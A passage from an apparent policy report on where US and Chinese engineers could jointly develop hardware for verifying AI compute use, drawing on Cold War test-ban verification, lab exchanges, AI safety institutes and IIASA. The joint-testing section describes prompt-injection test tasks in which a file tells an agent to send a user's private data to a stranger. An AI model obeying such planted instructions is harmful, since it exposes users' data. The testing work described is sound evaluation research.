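They got *A* and *B* from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allowed for the rock under the test site, which carries waves much better in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that a correction was necessary, but they recommended only about half the value the seismic data indicated, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Tests near the 150-kiloton limit therefore tended to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine find that with the best estimate of the correction,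 the measurements are consistent with every Soviet test having stayed within the limit.

Random error was a separate problem. American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With errors of that size, a cheat who tested at 200 kilotons would have about a 21% chance of a reading at or below the limit. Combining *Z* independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of *K*, reduces the overall factor to

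*F* = exp(ln *K* / √*Z*).

Combining estimates from three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, would give an estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But the weaker waves are hard to record from far away, so combining them required stations inside the Soviet Union. Averaging also doesn't remove the error from a wrong bias correction, which shifts every estimate in the same direction.

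The Reagan administration wanted a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration claimed an accuracy of a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. That would cut the chance of missing the 200-kiloton violation to under 2%. The claim depended on knowing the exact distance between the cable and the explosion. At a depth of 700 metres, a one-metre error in that distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as good.

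### Two explosions in 1988

In 1987 senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the argument by testing the methods on two real explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, which each side would measure. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988.

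The visitors had to place their instruments very close to a nuclear weapon, so the hosts worried about what else the instruments might pick up. The National Archives list of records from the experiment includes an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", a memo on intrusiveness, and security briefings for both teams. The device was presumably a filter that let the yield signal through and blocked signals about the weapon's design. If so, its purpose was certification, like that of an information barrier.

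The Nevada explosion, called Kearsarge, took place on 17 August. The two American CORRTEX recorders measured yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty's limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the American instrument had recorded a US violation. Distant Soviet seismic stations, a type of instrument that Washington had called unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, which TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department declared the explosion "in conformity" with the limit.

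The readings don't conflict. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.3 could read anything from about 108 to 182 kilotons. Kearsarge therefore gave no reason to think that the United States had cheated or that CORRTEX had failed. It did show that a single reading slightly over a limit is weak evidence of a violation, as Soviet officials had said for years about their own tests.

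The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The same day, before anyone could have analysed the data properly, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and that Moscow should accept its routine use (Reagan Library 1988). Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, described methods of this type as more intrusive than seismic ones. Van der Vink and Paine write that the US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion even though Moscow had given permission. Independent scientists therefore couldn't use the half of the experiment that bore directly on the accusations.

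### What followed for the treaty

The two governments completed new verification protocols, which provided for seismic and CORRTEX-type measurements. The US Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the experiment.

Van der Vink and Paine think verification was never the main obstacle. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and years of work on CORRTEX helped them put off a complete ban. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because somebody has to lay the cable beforehand. Paine wasn't a neutral observer. He worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban and had placed its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986. But a Pentagon official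 responsible for nuclear arms control described the same strategy after he left office in 1988. The timing also supports their view. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before ratification, so the new procedures never applied to a Soviet explosion.

The experiment was nevertheless fast. The second explosion came nine months after the two governments agreed to the experiment at the December 1987 summit, while the AVNG plutonium detector took about eight years. The experiment was faster mainly because the instruments already existed in 1988. The laboratories only had to agree on how to use them side by side, which is much easier than designing a new one together. This suggests that national laboratories would suit the tap project best near its end, once both sides have working taps to compare.

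### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The participating scientists valued the personal contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result. The laboratories continued to work together after the Soviet Union broke up. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes a six-day meeting in October 1998 at Snezhinsk, a Russian weapons-laboratory town, where Americans and Russians worked through how inspectors would operate under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They used an invented scenario to test the inspectors' strategy and find treaty provisions that the two sides interpreted differently. The tap project could test its specification in the same way, without anyone having to open a secret machine.

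Contacts with China's weapons scientists had begun earlier, on a small scale. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, agreed to return to China only if he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, asked for rock samples and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. According to a 2026 article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely. In return, the Americans shared what they knew about accounting for nuclear material and monitoring arms-control agreements. Both sides gained, but Chinese officials could fairly have considered Agnew's rock sampling intelligence collection.

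The three American weapons laboratories held a formal exchange with Chinese institutes, including CAEP, from 1995 to 1998. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program (1998)* lists long-lasting professional relationships among the exchange's aims and notes that the Chinese weapons institutes had much less technical experience of arms control.

In 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, alleged that China was using the exchange to steal classified information about nuclear weapons. The US government cancelled the programme (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014). Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories involved, rejected the committee's picture of uncontrolled contacts between weapons scientists in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*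 (1999). He wrote that elaborate controls had been in place from the start and that the exchange was only beginning to produce benefits. His paper also appeared in a critical volume from Stanford, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which challenged the committee's facts and inferences on several other subjects.

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos for part of this period, also disputes the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by imitation and theft. Di Capua, Hecker and the committee's members all had reputations at stake. But the exchange ended without anyone having to prove that a secret had leaked through it. Good internal controls didn't keep it going, because few people outside the laboratories knew about them. A joint AI project would need to show its rules to legislators in both countries before the first visit and keep records that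 an outside investigator could check.

The damage lasted a long time. In 2014 Nextgov was still reporting that the Energy Department was thinking about restarting contacts between the laboratories.

### Who may enter an American weapons laboratory

The law is now much stricter than in the 1990s. Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not enter the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories. The ban, which Ambrose (2024) reported as Congress prepared to vote on it, doesn't apply to people who are also US citizens or permanent residents.

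The Secretary of Energy can waive the restriction for an individual. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires the secretary to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before the visit, that admitting the person serves US national security, that the person will see no classified data, and that other agencies have helped to reduce the risks. The secretary must also certify that a background check found no "previously unreported" tie to a military or intelligence organisation. For the tap project, a CAEP engineer who declares a military employer could therefore in principle qualify, while a university physicist with a hidden tie could not.

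The ban has exceptions, but they don't fit AI well. One covers IAEA inspectors, and another covers people who exchange information about nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a binding international agreement. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement on AI, and lawyers might argue over whether a cap on model training counts as nonproliferation. The law also doesn't cover buildings that have no direct connection with the nuclear weapons mission, so Sandia could perhaps host Chinese visitors in one of those. But *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), a Department of Energy order of 31 March, describes the ban as absolute for "any facility" of the three laboratories, apart from public areas and the statutory waiver.

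The order exempts unclassified events outside the United States, so Sandia's engineers could meet Chinese colleagues in Geneva or Singapore, though export law would still apply to what they shared. At the department's other laboratories, Chinese and Russian citizens can still work on approved projects for up to two years at a time after a security check. If the work involves technology that the department restricts, the laboratory must explain how the visit benefits the United States, counterintelligence staff must vet the visitor, and an under secretary must approve the visit. AI chips would probably count as restricted technology. The under secretary may also approve whole categories of visits under an agreement between governments, which would remove the need for a separate decision on each engineer in the tap project.

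This route may also close. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, would bar National Laboratories in general from admitting certain foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens. The department's order shows that such visits were still possible in March 2026.

### Paired centres

Two centres, one in each country, would need far fewer visits. The US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced, worked this way. American and Chinese teams studied the same subjects, including cleaner coal, efficient buildings and electric vehicles, at their own universities, laboratories and companies rather than in a shared building. Each government paid for its own side and matched the other's contribution, while industrial members brought money and practical problems. The partners also agreed on technology management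 plans, which set out who would own an invention and how the others could use it.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that clean-energy cooperation with China had produced some results, but that the American agencies needed to monitor its performance better. This points to a weakness in the design, which is that teams at separate sites can easily do their own work and call it joint. That does little harm in clean energy, since a better battery is useful whoever invented it, but parallel work on a tap leaves each side with a device that the other has never examined.

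A pair of verification centres would therefore need duties that the energy centre didn't have. Each would send the other identical taps to dismantle, repeat the other's experiments and host its engineers for the final tests. The intellectual property plan would also need to change, because who owns a tap matters less than how the centres handle flaws in it. The plan should say how soon a centre that finds a flaw must tell the other, and whether it may publish if the other objects. Companies would still want their usual protections, since a chip maker that lends a manual to an American centre will ask whether its Chinese competitors can read it.

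The arrangement's greatest advantage is that each side has its own centre. If one government cuts off access, the other keeps its building, machines and trained staff. This independence also makes cooperation easy to abandon, and the two centres might then become ordinary national programmes.

### How the laboratories fare as hosts

A single national laboratory would not be credible to both sides, because one of the two governments controls it. The problem gets worse the closer the laboratory is to the people building AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a verification unit within a possible US government project to build AI as capable as humans in every cognitive area. Such a unit would have excellent access to hardware, but China would have good reason to see it as part of the AI race. Two laboratories with equal rights would be much more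 credible, because each side could make its own measurements instead of relying on the other's report.

The laboratories' main strength is security, but weapons laboratories such as Sandia hold secrets that make them poor places for foreign visitors. Argonne or Oak Ridge would better suit the American half of a joint test. Both have run very large computers and can build a testbed away from classified work. Peng Cheng Laboratory has the right hardware for the Chinese half, though Beijing would have to give American engineers access. Chips are less of a problem here than at most hosts, but the laboratories would still need the chip makers' cooperation.

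Each state's laboratories could immediately start the parts of the tap project that need no partner. Sandia could send engineers to help write the specification, preferably at meetings in a third country. The laboratories are less suited to the months of joint attack testing and revision, because every visit would depend on approvals that either government could withdraw.

They could return for the final comparison, as in 1988. Each laboratory would prepare a cluster and run an agreed workload on it, with both sides' taps on the same links. The host would also deposit a sealed record of the size and timing of a forbidden computation, then run that computation at some point. Both teams would submit their readings before anyone opened the record. They would then repeat the test at the other laboratory, with the other country's chips. The governments should agree beforehand on the largest error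 they will tolerate and on publishing the results from both sites, so that neither can declare success on the day of the second test.

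## AI safety institutes and their international network

American and Chinese weapons laboratories would have to rebuild an exchange that ended in 1999. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, already run joint tests through an international network. Using that network for joint verification research has two obstacles: China isn't a member, and the institutes mainly test models, whereas a verification tool such as a network tap monitors chips.

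### What the network does

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are institutes or similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to study AI's risks and capabilities, agree on good ways to test models, develop shared approaches to interpreting the results, and involve countries at every level of development. Most of these plans apply only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the statement doesn't oblige any institute to show the others anything.

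In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change but mentioned no separate secretariat. A joint project would therefore need a member to provide a building, and that country's laws would determine who could enter.

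The members have made the most progress on how to run and report a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they had agreed on by February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They hadn't agreed on how much to publish when the details could help someone do harm.

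In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, which is for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators publish as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as data on chemical weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. The tap project would need a similar rule for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

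### A joint test in nine languages

The members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. A larger third test, later in 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the part on fraud and leaks, testers gave two models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to open contained an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Others were vague, such as sending information to someone who shared a name with several other people. The tools only simulated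 these actions, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, or if it handled an innocent one safely. Refusing an innocent task outright counted as a failure. Human readers marked the results, and the testers also asked two other models to act as judges. They then calculated

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the judge model disagreed / tasks the human could assess.

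According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. In their best languages, the stronger model passed about 57% and the weaker one about 35%. Models passed up to about 99% in an earlier conversation-only exercise, but it used different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough. The judge models disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and they were too lenient in most languages.

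For the work on cyberattacks, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models on two public sets of hacking problems. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each problem and a limit on how much text an agent could process per attempt. Each institute then varied some of these. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the problems that the agents failed, which may have contributed to some of the failures.

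These results matter for attack tests on a tap, where a small difference in the rules can also change the outcome. Suppose an attacker has a 7% chance of defeating the tap on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. A state that wanted a favourable result could allow only one try, which would probably fail, and announce that the tap had resisted the attack. The specification should fix the number of tries, the time allowed and the tools. It should also require the testers to check whether an attack failed because the tap resisted it or because a server crashed.

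The exercise shows that institutes can divide up a large test and agree on common settings. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the participants were on friendly terms and used mostly public material. Singapore also ran the main tests on fraud and leaks itself and gave the other institutes guidance on grading the results. China would probably want to rerun those tests on its own machines.

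### Testing a model and checking a data centre

An institute that tests a model usually gets access from the developer, gives the model tasks and studies what it does. These tests may show that the model is good at finding software flaws, but they don't show whether the developer is secretly training another model or whether the data centre was used only for the declared work.

This difference is easy to miss because "verification" has more than one meaning. NIST, the American measurement institute, has a consortium of more than 280 organisations with a group on "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", where verification means checking that an AI system meets its design requirements. None of the consortium's six groups focuses on verification hardware. NIST's consortium is separate from the AI Verification Consortium that IFP has proposed.

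The network's joint tests and guide likewise concern models and the systems built on them. An individual institute could still be funding research on verifying how computers are used, so anyone looking for a host would need to ask each institute directly.

The institutes' testing overlaps with verification research in recomputation, where inspectors re-run declared work and have to allow for results that differ between machines even when the declaration is honest. Institutes already run the same open model with the same settings in several countries, so they could help measure those differences.

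### The American institute

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements weren't legally binding. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities.

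Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that, under its new mandate, CAISI would help companies write voluntary security standards and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and work closely with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A Chinese engineer visiting CAISI would therefore be working with people whose job includes finding hidden weaknesses in Chinese AI. Their experience would be useful in the tap project's attack tests, but their role makes CAISI a poor choice to run them.

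By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The article relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's officials. In November, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent director. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, but a halt in publication would be a serious defect in a host that has to report failures.

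Head Topics also reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year. The $15.1 million of hardware in the tap project's budget would use all of the centre's funding for 18 months.

The centre's legal position is also weak because Congress hasn't yet written the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to do so, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti wrote that House Republicans still hoped to pass AI legislation co-written by Obernolte before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. That legislation would write the centre into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

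A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to redirect the centre partway through a joint project. If the House misses the January deadline, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects those majorities to press for frontier-model safety laws but considers the scope and timing uncertain.

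### Britain and Singapore

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to run a large project. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Britain also wants a diplomatic role. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI rules at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

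But the institute depends on American companies for the models it tests, and Washington has shown that it can interrupt that access. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. Rozen reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the tests would resume, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

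If Washington made the institute choose between access to American models and a joint project with Chinese engineers, the institute would probably give up the project, because it needs the models for its main job. China could reasonably raise this concern. Britain could reduce the risk by getting Washington's written consent before the project began.

Singapore's institute has the most relevant experience of organising a joint test. For the third exercise, it prepared instructions for the people marking the results and led the analysis across languages. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the work as a step towards a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages. The institute has also written about testing a whole AI system rather than the model alone, which is closer to the problem of a tap connected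 to a busy cluster. An institute can coordinate work that takes place elsewhere, so whether Singapore would be a good neutral site is a separate question.

### China's counterpart

In July 2024, Andrew Yao, China's most prominent computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, called for a Chinese institute that could work with those of other countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The network began without China four months later.

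The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) followed in February 2025, launching at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a group of well-connected experts, including Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The association brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at its centre, and the association's address and telephone number are there.

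CnAISDA's organisers describe it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself, although several of its members do. They found its claim to have government support credible but couldn't establish exactly how the relationship worked. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

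This limits what CnAISDA can promise. It can organise meetings, put foreign scientists in touch with the right Chinese institution, carry proposals to officials and gather voluntary promises from companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that a set of company safety commitments reappeared under CnAISDA's name in 2025, but that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was absent from this second round. Nothing in CnAISDA's known structure suggests that it could order Huawei to lend chips, license a Chinese engineer to explain them, or approve the export of a recording. The tap project would need those permissions from the government.

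The China Center for Information Industry Development, one of CnAISDA's less prominent members, could perhaps introduce the project to chip manufacturers. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. But it also provides testing services to the military industry, so American officials would examine any contact with it closely. The project would do better to sign an agreement with a named Chinese laboratory, backed by a ministry, than with CnAISDA as a whole.

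China is still not a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described CnAISDA's launch as a bid to join, but the July 2026 member list is the same as the 2024 one. No Chinese institution took part in the third joint test, even though Mandarin was one of its nine languages. CnAISDA's unclear status would complicate an application, because the network's founding statement describes its members as government institutes and offices with a government mandate.

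### A treaty overseen by institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes much more power. A network of them would oversee the most advanced models. The institutes would set a threshold for the computation used in training and revise it as algorithms improved. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and management.

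The threshold has an advantage over a rule about dangerous abilities, because it is a number that people can calculate before training begins. The calculation is roughly

training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for models that may pose systemic risks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them would take about 289 days to reach the threshold, and 10,000 about 29 days. To check a developer's figure, inspectors need to know how many chips it used and for how long, which they can't learn by testing the finished model.

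Scholefield and colleagues propose getting this information from other sources. Their treaty would require cloud companies to report how much computing their customers used. States would also track chip sales, use satellites to look for data centres and allow inspections. They consider verification hardware less feasible at present than any of these methods, and make its use depend on further research, some of which the institutes could do. States could sign such a treaty without a working tap, although having one would strengthen it.

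The treaty would need both the United States and China as parties, so a network made up mostly of American allies is open to the objection that it can't be a neutral judge. If China joined the present network and members decided by majority vote whether a Chinese model had to pause, China would have one vote in eleven. A veto would protect China from the other members but would also let it block a justified decision. The United States would have the same reason to insist on a veto.

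Even equal votes wouldn't solve the problem of access. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that secrecy may prevent an institute from closely examining other countries' models. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. China would have to believe the American centre's report that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to believe a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese model. Without a way to check those reports, each country would distrust the other's institutes instead of its companies.

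Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states. The institutes could then supply methods without judging rival states' conduct, which answers part of the objection.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel on AI. All 193 UN member states set up the panel, so the link might give China more say in how the institutes define and measure risk. It would help less with inspecting a particular tap, because each government wants its own engineers to do that.

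### Joining one project

China could work with the network's members on a single project without joining the network. The third joint test was already flexible enough to allow this. Three institutes ran the hacking tests, others helped analyse the records, and the United States did not take part but remained a member. A separate agreement could add a Chinese laboratory to a future test without giving China a vote on the network's other business.

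This reply to the neutrality objection works well for research, because scientists can finish an experiment without agreeing on who should judge a treaty violation. It is much weaker for treaty oversight, which needs permanent rights that no member can withdraw when a project ends. China would also be at a disadvantage if it had to use a guide that ten other members had written. The partners should write the rules of a joint project together and use the guide only where both sides accept it.

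A sensible first project would run the same open model on Nvidia and Huawei clusters, with the same settings and a fixed source of randomness. Each side would publish its results, then repeat the other's run. The differences between runs would show how closely an inspector can expect a re-run to match when nobody has cheated. Shanghai AI Laboratory could be the Chinese partner, since it has published its own tests of frontier AI risks. The project would need no secret models or private training methods, although American participants would have to check export rules before working with Huawei's hardware.

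If the results were too different to be useful, both governments would find out cheaply, before paying for a trusted cluster. They could then decide whether to fix the software or look for another method.

### Model access and chip access

The institutes are credible on questions about models, especially when they publish enough for others to repeat a test. They are less credible as judges between the United States and China, because one is American and most of the others belong to US allies. It would help if an American and a Chinese scientist shared control of each test and Singapore's institute kept the schedule. The American side would also have to be more open than it has been. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't released records of its consortium's meetings or achievements.

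The institutes have some practice in protecting secrets, since companies give them models before release. But keeping an American company's secrets from the public is easier than keeping them from a Chinese colleague in the same office. The joint tests largely avoided this difficulty by using public problems and simulated tools. The institutes would need help from a more secure laboratory before joint research used a real company's traffic.

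Hardware is the institutes' weakest point. Even the deepest access to a model, including its weights and internal calculations, doesn't reveal how a chip sends data to its neighbours. An agreement with OpenAI gives an institute no right to Nvidia's confidential manuals. Nvidia's membership of the American institute's original consortium might make an introduction easier, but it didn't oblige the company to hand over a chip design. The institutes also generally need working computers, whereas the tap project needs some that people are allowed to saw open. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may tighten restrictions on AI chip exports before the new members arrive.

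| Stage of the tap project | What institutes could do | Help they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define a successful detection, acceptable error rates and the rules for reporting | Chip and network engineers from both states |
| Design | Supply sample workloads and test the analysis software | A hardware team and the makers' documents |
| Checks after manufacture | Very little | A laboratory that can scan and dismantle chips |
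| Attack testing | Set the rules, disguise forbidden workloads and try software attacks | Breakable machines and experts in physical attacks |
| Acceptance | Explain the software results to their own governments | Each side's own hardware inspectors |

Britain and Singapore could start on the specification before the American centre has a director, because they can write the first draft without chips or secret information. They should bring in Chinese and American engineers before writing it.

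## Research centres in neutral countries

American and Chinese engineers need somewhere to meet to write a specification together, and each government will want a place that the other doesn't control. A neutral country seems the natural choice. Negotiators have to check separately whether it stays out of military alliances, can import the newest chips, and can protect a laboratory's files from its own courts, because a country can meet the first condition and fail the others.

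### The parts of neutrality

| Part | What to check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Whether the host has a defence treaty with either side or lets its forces use local bases | The host |
| Host-state law | Whether local courts or ministries could seize equipment or close the laboratory | The host |
| Immunity of premises and archives | Whether an agreement keeps officials out of the building and its records | The host and the founders |
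| Visas | Whether both sides' engineers can stay as long as the work takes | The host for entry, each home government for exit |
| Intelligence exposure | Which agencies can watch the staff and their communications | Nobody completely |
| Funding | Whether the laboratory could survive if one side stopped paying | The founders |
| Advanced chips | Whether the laboratory may import them and let both sides work on them | Mainly Washington, and Beijing for Chinese chips |

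Countries often meet some criteria for hosting this research but not others. Norway has rare experience from designing an information barrier with Britain, but it belongs to NATO. The United Arab Emirates is building some of the world's largest data centres, but it obtained American chips partly by promising to keep them from China.

Staying out of alliances can make chips harder to get. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have let companies ship advanced AI chips fairly freely to 18 close partners, including Norway and Britain, but would have limited shipments to Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. Commerce dropped the rule in May 2025, but a later rule could rank countries the same way.

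A laboratory gets legal protection from a host-state agreement, in which the host promises not to exercise some of its usual powers. Typically, police can't enter without the director's consent, courts can't demand the archives, and nobody can sue the staff over their official work. Protecting the archives matters most to the tap project, because they would include the list of unfixed flaws. However, governments usually reserve full immunity for organisations created by treaty.

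### An East-West institute in Austria

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Laxenburg, near Vienna, is a well-documented case of rivals sharing a research institute. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large, complicated systems such as energy supplies, forests and hospitals. President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed the institute in 1966, and 12 national organisations founded it in October 1972. McDonald, who worked at the institute, tells its history mainly from American documents in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998).

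The Americans wanted the institute to be in London or Paris, and American academics ranked Vienna very low when the organisers asked where they would be willing to work. Soviet negotiators preferred Vienna because it was near, cheap and neutral, and because Austria offered facilities and tax privileges. France was the last competitor, but the cost of renovating its site kept rising, and it could match Austria's privileges only through a formal agreement between governments. Neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one, because an East German organisation was among the founders. Laxenburg, near Vienna, won a divided vote in which cost and legal form mattered at least as much as neutrality.

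The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the institute's $3 million budget, and the other members shared the rest. An American directed it and a Soviet official chaired its council. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto, though the council nearly always decided by consensus. At first, every cheque needed both an American and a Soviet signature. The two signatories were often in Massachusetts and Moscow, so the first director, Howard Raiffa, paid urgent bills from a separate Ford Foundation fund. The tap project should require two signatures to move a sealed device, but not for routine purchases such as cables.

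Raiffa asked each member country for research topics, found that none had universal support, and chose a mixture with something for everyone. He favoured long-range problems because governments seemed less likely to interfere with them. In 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on the Law of the Sea negotiations as too political. Some members also wanted to approve papers before publication, but the institute avoided this by printing a disclaimer that the authors' views were their own. A verification laboratory could use the same disclaimer for its findings, though it would still need to review them for technical secrets.

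### When Washington stopped paying

The Reagan administration ended its support for IIASA in 1982. Its science adviser complained of Soviet abuse of the institute and a lack of reciprocity, and also cited martial law in Poland, which had nothing to do with the research. In 1981, a British magazine had accused the Soviet official responsible for IIASA's external relations of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned immediately. According to McDonald, people still disagree about whether the classified record justified the American withdrawal.

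Because the members were formally non-governmental, the United States could remain a member without its government's involvement. The National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership. It raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57% of the American dues. Under the founding formula, the United States owed a third of all dues, so the 43% shortfall came to about 14% of the total, which an institute can survive. But the damage spread to other members. Britain's Royal Society left, French support declined, and the Soviet leadership decided to withdraw, although the council's chairman, Jermen Gvishiani, got that decision reversed.

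When Washington began to consider paying for individual projects at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) again, security checks meant that each proposal took 14 or 15 months to review. Full political support returned only around 1990. As at IIASA, private donors could pay a verification centre's staff for a few years, but they couldn't issue export licences. American export rules covered IIASA's equipment even in Austria, and the institute rearranged its computer connections in response to Washington's security concerns. A tap project subject to similar rules might lose access to chips even if it kept its building.

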